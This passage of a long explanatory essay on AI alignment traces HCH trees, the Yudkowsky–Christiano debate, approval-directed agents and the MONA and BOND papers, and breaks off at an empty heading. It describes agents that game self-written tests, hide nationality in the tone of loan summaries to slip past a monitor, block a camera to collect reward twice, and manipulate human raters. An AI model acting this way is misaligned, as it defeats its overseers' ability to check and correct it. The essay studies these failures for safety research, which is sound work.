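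The other reason is safety. Evan Hubinger, who defended training models to imitate HCH, argued that HCH is just a group of humans. If they can be instructed not to do things like running arbitrary programs, he thought, there is a strong case that the group would be aligned, meaning it would try to do what people want. Rohin Shah saw no good reason for excluding brute force. In a tree of 10³⁰ people, or even a billion, he did not expect the reasoning to look anything like one person's, and he thought methods closer to brute force became much more feasible at that scale. He may well be right about what such a tree could do, but anyone who accepts his reply gives up the resemblance to ordinary human reasoning, which was the main reason to expect the tree to be safe.

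Instructions alone would probably not keep search out of a tree. In the tree that tests six options, the workers at the bottom each get a request to run one test, and those above them get a request to find the fastest of ten results. Both are normal requests. A rule against comparing ten results would also prevent much of the useful work a tree can do.

The laboratory could attach to every question the full list of questions above it, which the reader with the proof example had suggested as a way to catch circular questions. A worker near the bottom would then see five earlier questions that each fixed one more option, recognize an exhaustive search and refuse to take part. This should catch crude cases, but not a search that workers carry out by following a program they don't understand. A worker told to change a 0 to a 1 in a table, with a list of similar instructions above it, can't tell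 whether the program is sorting names or looking for a message that will deceive its reader.

Letting workers see more would help them notice, but it would also leave them more exposed to texts that corrupt their readers, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A worker who falls for such a text can pass it on to others. Researchers distinguish low-bandwidth trees, where each person sees a few words at a time, from high-bandwidth trees, where each person sees much more. Low bandwidth is a defence because a message of a few words leaves little room for a corrupting text. But people who see only a few words can't use much judgment, and critics have doubted that they could do anything complex except by running programs they don't understand. Hubinger preferred high bandwidth and was sceptical that low-bandwidth trees could do very much. So a ban on opaque programs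 is easiest to follow in high-bandwidth trees, which are also the most exposed to corrupting texts.

Hubinger also argued that if careful instructions make HCH weaker, that is a problem for its competitiveness (its ability to keep up with other AI systems), not its alignment. A reader replied that by this standard anybody could make HCH aligned by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view, saying that an HCH made of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. That is a plausible guess, but it implies that the instructions may make HCH less useful as well as milder.

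Christiano did not rely on a ban. He noted that people sometimes solve problems through creative insight, and that a tree could imitate this by searching through possible solutions, perhaps sampled from what a person would propose. He acknowledged that this introduces powerful optimization, which might find a "solution" that works by attacking whoever evaluates it. He hoped that the evaluation could be far larger than the search. In principle, a tree could give each of a million candidates its own million workers to look for problems.

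The risk depends heavily on where the candidates come from. If the workers draw a million ideas from what an ordinary person would propose, the limit on best-of-n selection applies, and a harmful idea becomes at most a million times as likely. If the workers instead list every possible message of a given length, the list will include the most effective attack of that length, and the evaluators have to withstand it. A ban on listing every possibility therefore seems worthwhile even to someone who accepts other kinds of search.

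### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote down his objections to Christiano's plan, warning that he might have misunderstood it. Christiano, then at OpenAI, added his replies, and MIRI published the two together.

Yudkowsky started by saying that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole, a point he expected others to accept. To explain it, he reversed an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in notes written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules for matching and copying symbols to write replies that make sense to Chinese readers. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

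Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion because he thinks the whole system of man, rules and paper can understand Chinese although the man does not. On this view, a part's failure to understand Chinese need not carry over to the whole, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect a part's alignment to carry over any better. If the room orders dinner by exchanging notes with a Chinese restaurant, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

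Yudkowsky thought Christiano's tree had the same structure. When he asked what a large one would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each live for a single day, pass around the phone numbers of other people, and have no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". By his account, Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

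The argument depends on what the people in such a tree understand. Yudkowsky usually thinks of an agent's alignment as applying to the things the agent understands, so it makes no difference whether people who act as transistors are good. Letting them write a different symbol whenever their conscience tells them to doesn't help, because they don't know what any of the symbols are for.

### From arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization

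Christiano had earlier asked Yudkowsky to name something that a system like his could never achieve. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of its error. Knowing how the slope changes would allow better steps, but the full table of this information, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Hessian-free methods calculate only the table's effect in the directions that training needs, without writing out the table.

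Yudkowsky imagined the workers as copies of one agent, each running for at most a day in total. A copy starts out knowing concrete arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization without simply operating a computer that runs a more intelligent AI. He admitted that the method was already out of date, but said he had picked it because no everyday metaphor explains it. People can grasp second derivatives by thinking of acceleration, but he thought nobody could use this method in an engineering design without really understanding calculus. If the copies did succeed, he expected their role to be like that of an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

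He believed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things, but he had doubts about workers who live for one day and who, as he understood the plan, might be less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that any number of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Christiano replied that his case did not depend on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought systems become misaligned because of specific optimization pressures inside them, and he wanted to keep those pressures out. His goal was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them into something more capable without doing any other problematic optimization, and then repeat the process.

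When a critic later accused him of assuming that this would work, he answered that he had only stated a goal, and he listed several ways harmful optimization might enter the tree. People in the tree may optimize deliberately to stay competitive, and may be unable to keep that optimization aligned. Some workers may at times start to pursue harmful ends of their own. Patterns of thought may also spread from worker to worker because they are good at spreading, whatever their merit. The message that persuades every Hugh to pass it on would be an extreme case, and it could arise even if nobody deliberately set up a selector.

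In another discussion, he also answered the calculus example. He argued that a group can hold anything people can state formally, with different workers responsible for different parts of a definition or theory. A trained mathematician's intuition is a faster way to reach conclusions that the formal rules would also reach, and speed doesn't matter in an ideal tree. This is a good answer to the claim that one-day workers could never handle calculus. It is less convincing about how they would invent it, since someone has to decide which definitions are worth writing down.

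Christiano saw that the answer also raises Yudkowsky's other worry. Workers who only apply formal rules to a theory may be unable to tell whether it merely makes predictions or is itself an optimizer with its own aims. Christiano thought a tree could check for this. A theory that plots against its users has to contain reasoning about how to do so, and he hoped workers could break down and inspect this reasoning like any other problem.

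Yudkowsky then described a tree so large that it in effect runs a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies candidates and selects those the workers score highest. He expected this search to find ways to manipulate the workers. In the text that MIRI published, Christiano conceded that "even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization", and that this would put his project back at square one. His method works only if a tree can become more capable without such optimization, and he thought this depended on how far people can break thinking into pieces.

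### Looking for a rule that is both useful and mild

After that concession, the two men agreed that mildness does not pass automatically from the workers to the tree. The tree that tests six options is enough to prove this. But the Chinese Room argument shows only that some ways of combining aligned workers produce an unaligned whole, and the tree that compares two logs combines its workers without this problem. Christiano needed a rule for combining workers that stays mild on every question and still lets them discover things none of them knew, but he had only a description of what the rule should achieve.

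A laboratory that wanted mild results could try having every worker report, along with its answer, how many bits of selection went into it. A worker who keeps the best of ten answers would add 3.3 bits to the chosen answer's total, and a worker who combines several answers would add their totals together. The root of the log tree would then receive a total of 0 bits, and the root of the six-option tree would receive 20. The laboratory could reject any answer above, say, 10 bits.

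This accounting works only if the workers know when they are making a choice. Workers who execute a program they don't understand would report 0 bits for every step, since each comparison would look to them like ordinary arithmetic. The rule would therefore also need to ban opaque programs, with the difficulties that such a ban brings. The limit would also make it harder to find good ways to split a problem. If one in 10,000 possible splits works, finding it takes about 13 bits, which is already over the limit.

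Whether a useful and mild rule exists therefore depends largely on how often workers think of good splits without much selection. Wentworth's experience of organizations suggests that they seldom do. More capable workers would do so more often, just as better assistants reduce the need for selection along a chain. But more of the tree's ability would then come from the workers, and the plan would lose the appeal of using small, weak workers.

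### The experiment Christiano wanted

Christiano thought one obvious way to settle the matter was to run an experiment. Inventing Hessian-free optimization was not a feasible test, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He believed a tree could do things that seemed even harder to him, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder. So he proposed that they first look for "concrete, simple tasks" about which their intuitions differed, and then test those.

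Ought's programming relay, which began that September, is the nearest experiment in time. But it had no tree of questions, and its players already had years of education in mathematics and programming, so it had little to do with whether workers can jointly acquire a concept that none of them has. Ought had already identified this problem as especially difficult. Its example was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, to be solved by people who haven't read the first half and have 15 minutes each. Ought said it wasn't clear how to do this, and suggested that workers might start by turning the relevant parts of the textbook into detailed formal statements.

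The million-move puzzle run by Meyerson and colleagues came closer in scale, but it tested only execution and required no invention. AlphaEvolve discovered new algorithms, which Christiano had thought out of reach, but this is evidence for the power of selection. AlphaEvolve's models also started out knowing far more mathematics than Yudkowsky's workers were allowed to learn in a day.

A fair test would need workers who don't know the answer, and current language models already know calculus. Researchers could train a model on text without calculus or anything that depends on it, then ask a tree of copies, each working only briefly, to find the slope of a curve at a point. They would have to record every question and answer, because success alone would not show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right. If the copies had tried thousands of formulas and kept the one that fitted, or had followed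 rules that none of them could explain, the tree would have succeeded in the way Yudkowsky feared. The result would support Christiano only if copies that understood their own questions had worked out the idea in steps that each of them could judge.

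## Agents that take the step their overseer approves most

The workers in Christiano's tree answer questions, but an AI that does research also has to act. It edits code, starts experiments and sends messages, and something has to choose among the actions open to it. In 2014, before he described the tree, Christiano proposed a way of choosing that gives the AI no goal of its own. An AI called Arthur works for an overseer called Hugh, and chooses every action by the same procedure:

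1. List the available actions.
2. For each one, predict the rating that Hugh would give it if he thought about it at length.
3. Take the action with the highest predicted rating.

Christiano used the term "approval-directed" for an agent that takes the step its overseer would rate highest, while a goal-directed agent ranks actions by their outcomes. Suppose a laboratory wants faster training, and the agent can measure which parts of the code are slow, rewrite the data loader, or switch off the error checks. If switching off the checks saves the most time, a goal-directed agent will do that. An approval-directed agent will measure first, because its overseer would rate that step highest.

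This can make Arthur less successful. A goal-directed chess program plays winning moves even if Hugh can't see the point of them, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. On any single decision, Arthur does no better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of Christiano's essay, nonetheless gives reasons why the system could become much smarter than Hugh. Arthur might make billions of small decisions each second, and make each one as Hugh would after thinking about it in depth. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and a very long time. Christiano hoped the whole system would be strong but move only in directions Hugh endorses.

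The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe, Arthur waits. To choose ratings like these, Hugh has to know what Arthur is unsure about.

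### Careless ratings and wrong goals

Christiano's main argument for approval direction is that mistakes should reduce performance without causing surprising failures. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent, Arthur, does mediocre work and somebody notices. If Arthur turns out much cleverer than Hugh expected, it doesn't use all of its cleverness. A slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because an agent pursuing it has a reason to hide the problem from people who would correct the goal. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding it, and it will even look for faults in its own design if Hugh wants it to. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that Hugh would not approve of being killed.

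This is convincing for errors unrelated to the choice at hand, such as a tired Hugh giving every action the same rating. It is less convincing for errors that favour particular actions, because an agent that takes the highest-rated action will tend to pick those actions. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a personal wiki page, IssaRice asks whether agents of this kind are possible or turn out to be goal-directed. Strong optimization can return to such a system in several ways, most of which Christiano anticipated.

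### Messages that fool Hugh

Taking the highest-rated of three actions does little harm. But if Arthur's next action is to send Hugh a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible messages. If one of them would mislead Hugh into giving it the top rating, and Arthur can compare them all and predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur will send it.

Yudkowsky's prediction about a huge tree manipulating its own workers rests on the same weakness. In the exchange that MIRI published, he wrote that such people "are not secure systems", and that by default he expected a much smarter system trained for their approval to hack them. He also pointed out that it is easier to check that a piece of work does what was asked than to check that it does nothing else. Running a program shows whether it solves Rubik's Cubes, but not whether it also makes the computer's memory transmit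 mobile-phone signals. A rater who sees only the solved cubes will approve of both versions equally.

Christiano had several defences against attacks on the rater. One is to define the rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action *instead of* carrying it out. In a discussion with a critic, he considered an agent that can either do nothing or manipulate Hugh. With invented numbers, the four relevant ratings might be these:

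| | Doing nothing | Manipulating Hugh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugh's rating | 0.9 | 0 |
| Manipulated Hugh's rating | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the rating it will actually receive manipulates Hugh, because that earns it 1 instead of 0.9. Arthur only predicts how Hugh will rate each action, and doesn't count the action's effect on Hugh. If Arthur thinks Hugh will end up manipulated with probability h, doing nothing scores 0.9 × (1 − h) and manipulating him scores h, so Arthur manipulates Hugh only if h is above about 0.47. The prediction could still be self-fulfilling, with Arthur manipulating Hugh because it already expects to. Asking Hugh about an action that doesn't happen sets h to zero and removes that danger.

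The defence works against actions that change Hugh, but not against proposals whose descriptions mislead him, since he has to read a description to rate the proposal.

Another defence is to keep the actions small, so that no single one can contain a whole plan for seizing control. Hugh can then watch a plan unfold and step in. This protects well against sudden attacks but less well against persuasion. Arthur could write the 100-word message one word at a time, choosing among 1,000 words at each step. If Hugh rates each word by how good the finished message will look to him, Arthur still ends up writing the misleading message, and about 10 bits of selection per word add up to about 1,000 bits. Small actions help against persuasion only if Hugh has his own reasons for approving each one.

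Christiano also suggested making Arthur's thinking, not just its actions, approval-directed. An agent built this way wouldn't search for a message that exploits Hugh's mistakes. Hugh would rate the message highly, but he would rate the steps of the search badly if he saw them. In principle this is the best of the defences, because it prevents the search. But nobody rates the individual steps inside a modern neural network. Training shapes them, and training is itself a selection process that keeps whatever scores well. In 2014 Christiano thought search over such black boxes probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later decided it probably could, and made dealing with this kind of training his main priority.

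Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relied on what he calls informed oversight, in which a smarter agent rates the weaker one and has some insight into how it thinks. For example, the weaker agent might share its internal weights with a second agent that produces explanations. Such an overseer could notice the phone signals. Christiano paired this with methods for finding the situations in which an agent is especially likely to behave badly. He thought both were hard problems, and said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed.

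### Arthur's help in judging Arthur

Christiano proposes to get an overseer smarter than Arthur by bootstrapping. The idea is that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one. When Hugh rates an action, he may consult a new copy of Arthur, which he oversees with the help of another copy. The laboratory could ask Hugh to actually rate some randomly chosen actions and train Arthur to predict his ratings. At first Arthur is little help. As it improves, it helps Hugh give better ratings and learns from them, and this continues until the limit is set by technology rather than by the overseer.

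The process is safe only if the overseer's advantage is large enough in every round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) examines a related scheme in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that same model. The overseer in this scheme is always at least as strong as whatever the model imitates. But the model may become stronger by doing the same work more compactly, and it must do so for the scheme to compete with other ways of building AI. Even a stronger overseer can miss a problem if hiding it is easier than finding it.

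Mistakes can also accumulate. If each round has a 1% chance of leaving a flaw that no later overseer catches, the chance that 100 rounds leave no such flaw is only about 37%. Later overseers are smarter, so they should find many of the earlier flaws, especially those that make Arthur's work worse. A flaw in the judging is harder to remove. If Hugh overrates confident explanations, Arthur will learn to give them, and the copies that advise Hugh about Arthur will have learned to do the same.

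Hubinger describes a subtler way for the copies to go wrong. He calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by some fixed standard, and non-myopic if it chooses by the output's consequences. A non-myopic model that a person consults might make its answers simpler, and so less useful, because simpler answers make the person easier to predict. This would improve the model's predictions but make the work worse, and no one would have approved the trade-off.

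### An overseer who looks ahead

Christiano advised Hugh to rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences. Hugh's ratings then reflect his long-range planning, and Arthur carries out Hugh's plan even though it only compares next steps.

Christiano later classed such agents as act-based, meaning that they serve people's short-term preferences as those people would see them after long reflection. A comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests without searching ahead, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after searching a huge number of continuations. An agent that always played the move chosen on reflection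 would decide one move at a time and play as strongly as the full search.

A system can look only one step ahead and still be a strong optimizer if its overseer looks much further. Christiano's defence is that the plan at least belongs to Hugh. Arthur gains nothing by adopting a scheme that Hugh can't follow, because Hugh wouldn't rate its steps highly. This is a real protection while Hugh is a person with modest foresight whose reasons other people can question. It is much weaker after many rounds of bootstrapping, because copies of Arthur then do most of the thinking behind each rating, and the search for good plans has only moved from the agent to the overseer.

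### Two hundred deleted tests

Christiano argued that if Hugh is coherent, steps that he rates highly will add up to behaviour that he approves of. People are often not coherent in this way. Suppose the laboratory runs 200 automatic tests on every new version of its code. Arthur proposes deleting the test that is least likely to fail, which makes testing about half a percent faster, and Hugh agrees. Then it proposes deleting the next one. If Hugh judges each deletion separately, the laboratory ends up with no tests, although he would have refused a single proposal to delete them all.

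One remedy is to also ask Hugh each week whether he approves of everything that has changed since the start. This would work for the tests, because a single number describes the damage. But many small research decisions may add up to a new theory or a reorganized body of code that no short summary captures. To judge that, Hugh would need the understanding of the whole that small steps were supposed to make unnecessary.

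Christiano recognized that an agent made of approval-directed parts may not be approval-directed as a whole. The combination may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, which Christiano considered an advantage, since a system limited to what Hugh understands can't exceed him by much. But he said in discussion that his largest concern about the scheme was whether approval-directed behaviour in the parts would produce it in the whole. He thought this might be more brittle than building a goal-directed system from goal-directed parts. He was probably right, because when every part pursues the same goal, later steps tend to make up for a bad earlier one. Agents that take the most approved next step don't make such corrections unless Hugh notices that something needs repair.

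### Supervising the process

In a related argument in 2022, Ought, the nonprofit behind the relay and the workspaces, favored having people check the steps of a system's reasoning over training the system end to end on the quality of the final result. The results of long-range forecasts or policy decisions arrive too late or never, so there may be nothing but the steps to train on. Ought was also concerned about specification gaming by powerful systems. It expected developers to find it hard to abandon whichever method became established, particularly training on results, and urged them to move towards process supervision early.

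Results in mathematics gave the idea some support. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had people label about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a model on these labels to score new solutions. When the model picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of problems. A model trained only on whether final answers were right did so for 72.4%. Supervising the steps improved the scoring, but the procedure was still best-of-n selection.

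Scoring each step doesn't remove the pressure towards bad long-range plans if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns steps that look good and that set up a high reward further on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed cutting this connection. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximizes

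rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

the sum of the immediate reward and all the expected later ones. Under MONA, it learns to maximize only

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. Arthur predicts ratings whenever it acts, whereas a MONA agent gets them during training, but the aim is similar, and the researchers cite Christiano's proposal as a forerunner.

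MONA targets what it calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward through two or more steps, none of which would have been enough alone. It predicts that people will find this much harder to detect than a single bad action, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

### Easy tests, gloomy summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program. The model earned reward when the program passed those tests. A frozen copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training.

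After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA scored lower on the tests the agents wrote for themselves and higher on good tests the researchers had held back.

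The loan environment made cheating harder to see. The model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the data, the applicant's nationality always determined the rewarded decision, while the sign of their cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe similar finances more negatively when the applicant was English, the nationality for which rejection was always rewarded. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality had little effect on its performance.

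A mistake in one experiment complicates the explanation that the monitor taught the model to hide things. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. They thought this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this tendency shaped what it tried.

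The third environment is a 4 × 4 grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can collect the reward twice. An agent that optimized one step ahead, guided by an overseer with good foresight, didn't learn this trick, while agents that optimized over longer horizons did. With noise added to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, though even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without cheating. In a larger version, where cheating took more boxes, the agent could use longer horizons without cheating. In a realistic setting, nobody would know in advance how many steps the worst trick takes.

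In the two language-model environments, both methods received the same rewards, so the difference in results came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the evidence about its use elsewhere is weaker. Two of the environments have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to make cheating likely. A fourth, in which pairs of agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled into the collusion the researchers expected.

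### Where the strength comes from

Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the overseer's foresight is ideal, an agent that optimizes one step at a time finds the best possible policy for the whole task, as measured by the reward in use. They also proved that approval based on an expert's expected results gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. These theorems are reassuring about usefulness, but they also mean that a chain of single steps has no built-in limit on its strength. If the agent in the camera world is rewarded for every box, and the overseer's foresight is ideal for that reward, the one-step agent will block the camera. In the experiment it didn't, because the researchers took the foresight from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way.

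A weaker version of the problem appears when approval depends on results. In the loan environment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of a summary with the result when a frozen copy of the model used that summary to make the decision. This should have stopped the agent from coordinating with its later self. Instead, the agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it without being trained to. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens in the world.

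Their paper ranks ways of producing approval by this standard. The safest and most restrictive is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. In the experiments, the overseer judged how useful an action seemed without watching what followed. An overseer could also delegate the forecast to something more powerful, such as a prediction market. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid up the price, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

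In bootstrapping, every gain in the overseer's foresight makes the agent more useful, but a forecaster that is good enough at predicting scores will also predict the scores that come from cheating. Christiano's informed oversight would have to forecast well and also explain why a score will be high to someone who cares about the reason.

MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer within a single step, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well. The program-writing agent could still look at its tests and hard-code the expected answers in one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. That may severely restrict a very capable agent, and they don't claim to know how small the steps would have to be.

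They also could not prove that shorter horizons always mean less cheating. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points by luck, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. An agent could similarly set up a trick by accident and then be one step from profiting. They considered such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks, which seems reasonable when the tricks are rare and complicated.

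### What the safety costs

MONA will almost by definition earn less of the reward that developers measure than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later called it brilliant. An agent that needs an overseer's foresight for every move would probably never learn to play it. In Go, giving up such moves would gain nothing, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is only a rough guide, a move that no expert understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the scoring, and people can't reliably tell which.

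For this reason, the researchers did not recommend using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers should first improve monitoring, and save MONA for agents too capable for monitors to catch. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. For example, an agent that is caught sending malicious code may learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing by compressing the code, because compression doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

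That advice depends on the gap between what agents can do and what overseers can follow, so it may no longer hold. But if one developer adopts MONA and its competitors don't, that developer has to accept a less capable product, and the paper offers no solution to this problem.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up in the camera environment, shows how much the results depend on a good overseer. In the training records that DeepMind released, ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA with ideal approval cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with learned models, which is what a real developer would have. The best of these agents also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

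Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, as the runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence, since an agent that has learned almost nothing hasn't learned to cheat. The learned overseer is also flawed as a test of MONA. It subtracts one model's prediction of cheating from another model's prediction of intended behaviour. Somebody has to recognize cheating to train the first model, but MONA's appeal was that it works when nobody can.

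### Pride in being honest

The 2026 post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* tries to separate Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents from his plan for building them, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person working with copies of the model. According to the post, IDA would probably never produce a very powerful system, but the intuition behind approval direction may be sound.

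The post builds on a comparison that the alignment researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that maximizes the output of its utility function has a reason to edit the function to return a higher number. If the agent instead judges every plan by its *current* function, the plan to edit it usually scores badly. Approval direction applies the same idea to people. An agent that maximizes a person's later verdict has a reason to deceive or brainwash them, but one that judges plans by the person's current view will reject brainwashing, because the person as they are now would hate it.

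The post discusses two difficulties that Demski saw. The first is that even one person considers several plans a second, so a useful AI would need billions or trillions of ratings, more than any staff of overseers could supply. A learned stand-in has to supply them instead, and its ratings may differ from the real person's. The second is that the stand-in knows only what the person knows. If an AI that is inventing a new technology considers an approach that depends on concepts its overseer has never met, the overseer's opinion of the plan is worthless. This is the same limit that applied to Arthur's single decisions, and Christiano proposed bootstrapping as a way around it.

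The post suggests human pride as a working example of something like approval direction. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could probably win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex honest. But the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it, so Alex tends to drop it before trying it on the real Hugh. People do sometimes behave this way even when they are certain that nobody will find out, so a capable mind can work this way at least part of the time. The post claims no more than this, and it disclaims any plan for turning the example into a safe AI.

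In the discussion, one reader wondered whether the smartest people choose mathematics because others can check the results, and seldom go into philosophy or long-term strategy because others can't. If human approval has trouble guiding people cleverer than their judges, the example of pride offers no evidence that approval can guide a cleverer AI. The author replied that imagined approval doesn't require a competent judge. Someone working on string theory may act as they think Jesus or a cartoon character would want, though neither could evaluate the work. The reader then raised a better objection, that nothing in the process corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is actually good. The same objection applies to a learned stand-in for an overseer, and the author had no solution.

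Another reader worried about whose approval would matter to an AI that works mainly among copies of itself. People often take their standards from the group they identify with, and copies might come to value one another's approval more than any person's. The same reader doubted the case against IDA because a language model had probably solved an open problem in mathematics. That shows a language model can go beyond what its human teachers knew, but not whether approval was responsible, since developers also train such models on checkable results.

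The reader also suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer can follow well enough to repeat the experiments. This would help with the unfamiliar concepts, because a new idea usually builds on older ones that a person can learn. But an AI trained to produce explanations that the simulated overseer accepts will also find false ones that it accepts. Repeating the experiments would expose many of these, but approval would then depend on results, so the laboratory would have to choose which results the overseer sees and exclude any that the AI can arrange for itself.

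## Training the parts on the selected output of the whole

The laboratory's script improves the training code but leaves the assistants unchanged. The laboratory could also train the assistants on the changes the script kept, so that they propose similar changes more often. It could then search again with the improved assistants, train them on the newly kept changes, and repeat. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce in a single pass what a larger process produced. Here the larger process is a thousand assistants and a script, and each round of training builds more of its selection into the assistants.

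Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper, worked out how fast this adds up when the copying is perfect. In a single round, as before, the winner ranks below u among the original model's outputs with probability uⁿ. Once a trained model reproduces those winners, the best of n of its own outputs ranks below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, so the exponent is now n². After M rounds the exponent is n^M, which means that M rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as a single round of best-of-n^M on the original model. With ten draws per round and normally distributed quality, the totals are:

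| Round | Bits added in the round | Bits relative to the original model | Average quality (standard deviations above the original average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 6.4 |

Every round, including the tenth, applies only a modest 3.3 bits of selection when measured against the previous round's winners, which are its starting point. But an ordinary output from round ten is one that the original assistants would produce once in ten billion attempts. The parts were weak at the start and no longer are, although no single round changed them much.

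The guarantee for one round, that no output becomes more than n times as likely, weakens at the same rate over repeated rounds. If the original assistants write some harmful piece of code once in a billion attempts, the bound allows it to become their usual output by round nine. Capping selection on complete outputs helps only if the cap covers all the rounds together.

In practice, the model copies the winners imperfectly, which can slow the loop. Suppose the laboratory keeps 10,000 winners from 100,000 draws in the first round. A model that only memorized them could never produce anything better than the best of those 100,000. To improve further, the model must generalize from the winners to outputs better than any it has seen.

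Sessa and colleagues proposed training in repeated rounds with n kept at 2, because a large n takes a lot of compute, is hard to choose in advance, and eventually over-optimizes the reward. This makes training more stable, but the strength of selection then depends on the number of rounds, so a developer who trains for longer increases it without changing n. The team also conjectured that scoring outputs by rank, rather than by the size of the reward, makes exploitation harder. Ranking stops one extremely high score from dominating, but a bad output that ranks first is still favored.

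### AlphaGo Zero

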